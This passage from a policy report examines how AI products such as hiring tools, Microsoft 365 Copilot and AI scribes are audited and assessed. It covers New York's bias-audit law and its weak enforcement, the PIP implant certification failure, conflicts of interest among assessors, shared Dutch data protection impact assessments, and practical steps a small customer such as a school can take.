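The researchers also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appeared in more than one place without explanation. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue's tools probably drew on some of the same analyses. The rules allow pooled data, so this may have been legal, but a job applicant reading JetBlue's report couldn't tell how much of it was about JetBlue.

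One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when data on the race or sex of most applicants was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool on any of them. The auditor may have audited only good tools, or clients with bad results may not have published them. Employers can also replace an old report with a new one at the same web address, as several did, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has got worse.

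Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The auditors among them said they had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the loose rules would let less scrupulous people choose whatever data gave the best result.

### Enforcement since 2023

The city could have made up for some of these weaknesses by checking the audits itself. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's efforts from July 2023 to June 2025 and called them "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

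DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but those often didn't reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% were misrouted. A rejected applicant would also have needed to know that a tool had scored them and that the audit was missing or wrong, and they were unlikely to learn either from a two-line rejection email. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

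The law was still in force in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) described the Comptroller's findings to employers. DCWP has become more assertive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

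It isn't clear whether DCWP has penalised anyone under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in mid-2025. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that ignored the law for a year could in theory owe more than $500,000. Tougher enforcement would probably produce more audits and fewer blank fields, but the supplier could still choose the auditor.

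### The breast implants that passed inspection

Europe's notified bodies have more power than New York's auditors, because a manufacturer can't sell a riskier medical device without a notified body's certificate. The manufacturer still chooses and pays that body. For the few AI systems that need an outside check under the EU AI Act, the supplier can likewise choose any suitable notified body.

The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Around 300,000 women received its implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told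 police that staff hid the evidence before visits. French health inspectors discovered the gel in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it, which is true, and that its job was to check the company's procedures, not the implants. PIP's customers had probably assumed that the certificate meant someone had checked the gel. The EU's highest court partly supported TÜV Rheinland's position in 2017, ruling that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act if they saw signs that a device might not comply.

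A notified body chosen by lottery could have made the same eight announced visits and found the same tidy factory, so the case doesn't show that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its business. But a body that competes for clients has little reason to offer more intrusive inspections than the law requires. The EU has since required notified bodies to carry out surprise audits, at least once every five years, of manufacturers whose quality systems they certify, though manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body.

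### Do reputation and liability keep assessors honest?

Assessors often reply that leniency would hurt their business, because their approval is worth paying for only while people trust it. Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan found support for this in Japan, where the accounting firm ChuoAoyama had failed to stop a huge fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. After the regulator suspended the firm for two months in 2006, about a quarter of its clients left. Japanese auditors faced almost no risk of lawsuits at the time, so fear of litigation is unlikely to explain why the clients left. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

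But ChuoAoyama's clients left after the fraud had come to light and a regulator had acted. An assessor's reputation suffers much less from mistakes that nobody discovers. Faults in hiring software can stay hidden for years, and the buyer may be happy with a lenient audit.

Credit rating agencies are another hard case for the argument, since they are few and well known. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Three firms produced over half of the New York audit reports. Such concentration may give assessors more to lose, but it didn't keep the rating agencies reliable.

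Liability can work even where customers don't care about accuracy, because the people harmed can sue. But it worked slowly in the PIP case. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable, and the Paris appeal court did not rule that it had been negligent until 2021, 11 years after the implants came off the market. The prospect of a judgment 23 years later would probably have given an assessor little reason to look harder in 1998. Suing over AI software could be even harder, because a rejected applicant would have to show both that the tool caused the rejection and that a better audit would have prevented it.

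### What accreditation requires

Accreditation means that an official body checks the assessors, but a certificate isn't enough on its own. Auditors in Gujarat were certified and could lose their licences, yet they still invented readings. The audits worked better when someone repeated their measurements.

ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that carry out inspections, at least makes an inspector's position clear. Its 2012 edition describes three types of inspection organisation.

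| Type | Connection with what it inspects | Whom it inspects for | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None: it doesn't design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain such items | Anyone | A firm that only tests other companies' AI products |
| B | A separate, identifiable unit of an organisation that does one or more of those things | Only its own organisation | A hospital group's unit that checks the software its hospitals use |
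| C | Part of an organisation that does one or more of those things, with safeguards to separate the duties | Anyone | A software company's testing team that also tests for outside clients |

A customer that sees "accredited inspection body" on a report should ask which type. The supplier can still choose and pay a Type A body, so Type A does not mean full independence. The standard requires inspection bodies to manage threats to their impartiality and forbids them to pay inspectors in a way that influences results. A firm can meet the pay rule by giving its inspectors a flat salary, even if the firm will lose the contract after a bad report.

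ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which lists income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality. Under the general standard, a certifier can't sell advice on management systems, and must wait at least two years after internally auditing a system before certifying it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how much time an audit needs.

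These rules help prevent a firm from assessing its own work, and the minimum time should make it harder to win business by offering a very quick audit. But the certificate covers the company's procedures, much as TÜV Rheinland's certificate covered PIP's procedures. A scribe supplier could have a certified process for investigating errors and still sell a product that often gets drug names wrong.

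## How can customers get an independent assessment they can afford?

Most customers can afford an independent assessment only if they share one. Dutch universities and government bodies do this for widely used products, and suppliers have changed their software as a result. A shared assessment can't cover how each customer will use the product, but a small organisation can do a useful part of that work itself.

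### How Dutch universities share a DPIA

SURF is an IT cooperative owned by more than 120 Dutch education and research institutions. Its Vendor Compliance team produces "reference DPIAs", each on a product that many members use. Gelpke, Brugman and Kornilova (2026) explain in *EDPB DPIA Template consultation* that members save the cost of each doing a full DPIA and can pool what they know about a supplier. The supplier also saves time because it answers the questions only once. The Dutch data protection authority has endorsed the approach, but each institution must still assess the risks of its own use.

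The Article 29 Working Party's smart meter example divides the work in the same way, except that the manufacturer does the general part instead of a customers' cooperative like SURF. According to *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025), SURF's members decide which products it assesses, and SURF always publishes the result. SLM Rijk, a government team, does similar work for ministries that buy from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

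SURF often hires Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy, to investigate. Privacy Company's *DPIA on TOPdesk* (2026), commissioned for more than 30 institutions, covers a platform that handles helpdesk requests. The team first read the contracts and technical documents, then interviewed TOPdesk's engineers and lawyers, as well as staff at an institution that uses the platform. It then set up test accounts at the institution and recorded the data the software sent over the network. The institution also asked TOPdesk to help it answer a request for the test users' personal data. This let the team compare TOPdesk's documents with what the software did.

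The assessment found nine high risks. Six were in the platform's design, and TOPdesk fixed four of those before the final version came out. The other three high risks were for institutions to deal with if they used the platform for sensitive information such as health data.

Privacy Company's *DPIA on Ans Exam* (2025) lists 17 risks in an exam platform, 13 of them high, including gaps in how the contract describes the supplier's use of data. The supplier fixed many of them during the assessment and promised to deal with the rest by the third quarter of 2026, and SURF will check that it does. Readers of the assessment can see how serious the problems were and what the supplier agreed to do about them.

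### Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented joint assessment of an AI product covers Microsoft 365 Copilot. The version it examined for education can search an organisation's emails and files to answer an employee's question, so Copilot may produce false statements about real colleagues or students.

The first DPIA, from December 2024, was 213 pages long and found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. SLM Rijk's memo to government IT managers, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), attributed the high risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of openness about how it used personal data. SLM Rijk had suggested remedies, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. SLM Rijk therefore advised that government bodies couldn't yet use Copilot in compliance with data protection law, though small, controlled pilots could continue.

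Microsoft then set itself a deadline of 4 April 2025. Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA* reproduces the letter. Microsoft made a specific promise on data retention, but on accuracy it mostly promised to discuss standards and "investigate options". It also wrote that it understood SLM Rijk would amend the DPIA to record that SLM Rijk's concerns had been addressed. De Ranitz's *Microsoft Update* later reported that Microsoft believed it had dealt with all four concerns before the deadline.

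The assessors checked this by testing Copilot again. In September 2025, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reported two medium risks and nine low ones.

| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft did or promised | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who asked for their data got incomplete and unintelligible results | Explained the empty fields and offered a reading guide | Low |
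| Customers couldn't tell what data Microsoft collected about their use of Copilot | Published more detailed documentation | Low |
| Copilot could give wrong or incomplete information about people | Promised changes to the screen design, among other measures | Medium |
| Microsoft could keep data about use for so long that someone might re-identify users | Set a general limit of 18 months | Medium |

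The retention limit improves on the old terms, which let Microsoft keep the data for as long as someone remained a user, plus 180 days. The Dutch municipalities' information security service, IBD (2025), pointed out that this could exceed ten years for a long-serving employee. Microsoft says the changes benefit all its commercial customers, so a school in Portugal may benefit from an assessment it did not pay for.

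Accuracy improved less. Microsoft can set a retention limit by changing a policy, but it can't make a language model truthful that way. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that in one test, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same source for all of them. Microsoft had also added a "Workplace Harms" filter, meant to stop Copilot from judging employees, but published only four sentences about its purpose.

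SURF first advised institutions not to use Copilot, then advised limited use with many precautions. Privacy Company stresses that the low risk ratings hold only if institutions take the recommended measures, such as blocking access to the Bing search engine and checking the quality of work produced with Copilot. Some of Microsoft's planned changes were confidential, so outside readers couldn't judge all the reasoning.

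*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), a 27 May post on Microsoft's Dutch site, reports that the latest reassessment kept both risks at medium. Microsoft disputes both, arguing that Copilot meets the GDPR's accuracy principle because people review its output and make the decisions, and that it keeps diagnostic data no longer than necessary. The first argument depends on users noticing the errors. According to IBD's summary of the original DPIA, misplaced trust in AI output is a known problem that the chatbot design encourages.

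A customer that relied only on Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) would have had to find these problems itself. The template broadly follows a sample form from Ireland's data protection authority, but a school using it would still need the equipment and skill to intercept Copilot's network traffic.

### What sharing costs

A joint DPIA is slow. SURF says that projects of 18 months are "no exception", and its compliance team had ten employees in June 2025. The price of the Copilot assessment isn't public, but if a similar one cost €240,000 (an invented figure), 120 members sharing the bill would each pay €2,000. A single college would probably never commission one on its own.

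Suppliers also have less reason to listen to a small group. Meulenkamp and Kappetijn joked about SURF having ten employees to Microsoft's 221,000. SURF could still bargain because it represented a whole sector, and regulators can strengthen a customer group's position. In 2021, Google agreed to reduce eight high risks in its education software after a DPIA for two universities. Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021) reports that the agreement averted possible enforcement by the Dutch regulator. Ten GP practices writing to a scribe supplier would have less purchasing power, and no regulator would be following the negotiation.

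Other countries can sometimes benefit from the Dutch work. *Recent developments in data protection and safeguarding privacy in digital education*, a paper for European education officials, notes that suppliers sometimes put the same terms in contracts elsewhere, though this depends heavily on the supplier. Customers also repeat each other's work. In February 2026, two Danish state agencies, Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, completed their own 245-page DPIA of Copilot, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse*. A second team may catch what the first one missed, but few small customers could read both documents.

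Sharing assessments can also favour large suppliers. Kimmijser advertises Copilot as the only AI product in the Netherlands to have been through a full DPIA. A less risky rival with fewer customers might wait years for SURF's members to put it on the list. Members also ask for assessments of products they already use, so they may not want to hear that they should stop using them.

A mistake in a shared assessment can affect every customer that relies on it. Suppose 120 colleges assess a product separately and each has a 5% chance of finding a hidden flow of data to an advertiser. On average six would find it, and the chance that all 120 miss it is only 0.2%. A well-equipped joint team might have an 80% chance of finding it, which is far better for the average college but leaves a 20% chance that nobody does. In practice the separate reviews would be less independent than this calculation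 assumes, and the six colleges might never tell the others. Members can reduce the risk by reporting problems after the joint team has finished. SURF asks institutions that use Copilot to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data.

They can also adapt the advice. The recommendation was not to use Copilot. IBD limited this to work with personal data, because a municipality could safely use the tool to write about a public event. It still advised municipalities never to use Copilot with medical or criminal data. IBD did this in a short note rather than another 213 pages, and a regional health body could do the same for its GP practices.

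### When a public body writes the template

NHS England publishes a free DPIA template for AI scribes. The page for *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA*, last edited in May 2026, tells practices that a DPIA is "highly likely" to be a legal requirement. This is because scribes usually process sensitive data on a large scale and evaluate personal aspects of people automatically, and the public doesn't yet understand the technology well. An employer in the ICO's recruitment review had no DPIA at all, and might have done one if it had been given the same advice about hiring tools.

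The template covers scribes used for individual care. It isn't specific to one supplier's product, so the practice still has to add the supplier's facts and its own arrangements. The practice should also check whether the supplier uses notes for anything beyond the patient's care, as Accurx does in its testing, because that use probably needs a separate explanation.

NHS England doesn't earn a commission on scribes, so the wording of its template should be less slanted than a seller's. But it promotes the use of scribes, so it isn't neutral. It also doesn't provide anyone to test the scribe along with the template. A practice can fill in every field with the supplier's answers and end up with much the same content as a supplier's draft.

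### When the developer drafts and a committee decides

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, designed an algorithmic impact assessment for companies that wanted NHS medical images to build AI systems. The company writes the first draft, because it knows what it plans to build. It discusses the possible harms with a panel of patients and members of the public, then revises the draft. A data access committee, which gains nothing from the product's sale, reads the revised draft and decides whether the company gets the images.

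The committee has more power than most customers because it can withhold something the company needs before the product exists. A hospital that raises objections after signing a contract has much less influence. The developer also has a reason to write a frank assessment, provided the committee rejects thin ones.

*Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022) reported that the NHS AI Lab had committed to a trial. The institute had also explored using an independent assessor to judge the quality of assessments, at least in the short term. It recommended extensive trials before anyone wrote such a process into law, and left open who should pay for public participation. Nobody seems to have published results from the NHS trial, so it isn't clear how long the process takes, what it costs, or whether the committee refused anyone.

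Even if it works, the process comes too early to replace the hospital's assessment. A company asking for chest X-rays can describe the model it wants to train, but not how a particular hospital will staff its radiology department at weekends three years later.

### Five hours in a room

Dutch public bodies have tried a cheaper method, in which the customer's staff discuss an algorithm with an outside moderator. Utrecht University developed the method, called the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which is separate from the FRIA in the EU AI Act. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 projects that tried it, eight of them in municipalities.

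The Interior Ministry commissioned the moderators. Teams of 3 to 20 people, with legal, technical and other backgrounds, worked through the questions in about five hours, usually spread over two or three days. A team of ten therefore spent about 50 hours of staff time, not counting preparation. Some teams finished early, while others needed longer to investigate the data or settle an argument.

Several projects invited the algorithm's outside developer to their meetings. The developer's staff could answer technical questions, and the customer's staff could immediately ask follow-ups, which they can't do with a filled-in template. But some developers found the meetings very time-consuming and said they would have to charge the client for the extra hours. A small municipality could agree on a price for this help before it signs the contract.

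Participants who had doubted the value of the sessions thought better of them afterwards, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The organisations had volunteered, and Utrecht University was evaluating a method it had developed. The pilot also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the discussions led to better decisions than an ordinary form would have.

Straatman and colleagues recommend a government-wide pool of moderators for smaller organisations, and say a moderator must be independent of the project. They also suggest coordinating assessments when municipalities use the same algorithm. The pilot didn't test whether one municipality could reuse another's answers, and some of the most valuable answers would concern local matters, such as who handles complaints.

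The method doesn't suit every product. SLM Rijk began a FRAIA of Copilot to gain experience, but stopped because the questions worked poorly for a general-purpose tool. A team can discuss what happens when software wrongly flags a benefit claim much more easily than everything an official might ask a chatbot to do.

### Plans for a market in assurance

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance sets out plans to develop a market of specialist firms that customers and suppliers can hire. The plans include a code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and work on what information suppliers should give them. These could help a council identify a competent assessor, but they wouldn't make hiring one cheap, and they would do less than a central fund like Gujarat's to make the assessor independent of the supplier.

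In 2026 AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of leading AI developers, proposed four levels of assurance. They range from audits with limited time and access to continuous checks in which auditors also look for signs that the developer is deceiving them. These levels would be useful because "independently audited" can currently describe almost any amount of scrutiny. A high level would show that auditors had examined the developer thoroughly, but a practice buying a scribe built on that developer's model would still need to know how often the scribe gets drug names wrong.

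| Arrangement | Who drafts? | Who pays or provides the time? | Who chooses the assessor? | What access does the assessor get? | Who can say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch joint DPIA | SURF or SLM Rijk, with Privacy Company | The customers' side | SURF or SLM Rijk | Documents, interviews and tests on the live product | Each institution, on SURF's or SLM Rijk's advice |
| NHS scribe template | NHS England writes the form and the practice completes it | NHS England, then the practice | The template provides no outside assessor | Whatever the practice obtains from the supplier | The practice |
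| Ada Lovelace Institute's process | The company that wants the data | The company drafts, and someone must fund the public panel | The body that controls the data | The company's draft and its answers to the panel | The data access committee |
| Dutch FRAIA pilot | The customer's team | The ministry paid for moderation and the customer gave staff time | The ministry provided the moderators | The developer answers questions, if invited | The customer |
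| Assurance market | The supplier or the assessor | Usually whoever hires the assessor | Usually whoever pays | Depends on the contract | The customer, if it sees the report before buying |

### What a small customer can do alone

Suppose a primary school wants an AI reading tutor that listens to children read aloud and marks their mistakes. The school doesn't belong to a cooperative like SURF, and the supplier has sent a completed DPIA. The head could start by leaving the file unopened.

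The head and a teacher should first write a page about why the school wants the tutor, which children will use it, and who could be worse off if it makes mistakes. They might list a child with a stammer, a child who speaks Polish at home, and a child whose parents refuse to let the company record them. The anchoring and prefilled-form experiments suggest that it is better to do this before reading the supplier's answers. A participant in the FRAIA pilot also found that a clear purpose made the remaining questions easier. But nobody has tested whether this order produces better DPIAs.

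The school can then keep an unedited copy of the supplier's draft and use the word processor to compare it with the final version. If only the school's name has changed, the head will see that before signing. Marking the supplier's text in the approved version records where each rating came from, though the disclosure experiments give little reason to expect that people will read it more carefully.

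Asking for test evidence has better support. The school should ask how many children the supplier tested, how old they were, and how the results differed for children with accents or speech difficulties. It could borrow questions from the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet. If the supplier sends a percentage without saying what it measured, the school should ask again, since many suppliers left such results out of their FactSheets.

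The school can also run a small test. Teachers could read 20 short passages aloud with deliberate mistakes, so that the school needn't upload any child's voice. If the tutor marks one passage in ten badly, the teachers have an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it marks one in a hundred badly, they have only an 18% chance, so a test with no failures would rule out a terrible product but not a mediocre one. A test with adult voices also can't measure how accurately the tutor marks six-year-olds. Still, Ontario's test exposed serious errors with only two recordings. Supply Ontario approved the scribes anyway, so the head should decide before the test what result would stop the purchase.

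The school should next ask someone outside the project to argue against buying the tutor. This could be its data protection officer, a governor or a teacher from another school. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who genuinely disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than people told to play devil's advocate, so a teacher with real doubts would be a good choice. There is little evidence that this improves the assessments that get approved. The Metropolitan Police's data protection officer asked good questions about Palantir, but the pilot went ahead. The head should at least have to answer each objection in writing.

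Finally, the school can publish the assessment, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. There is good evidence that publication exposes faults, since it allowed outsiders to recalculate the score of Canada's Knockri pilot and find the gaps in New York's bias audits. There is less evidence that it makes people write better assessments, and parents may never read this one. But another school considering the same tutor could reuse the questions and the 20 passages, and ask the supplier to explain any answers that had changed.
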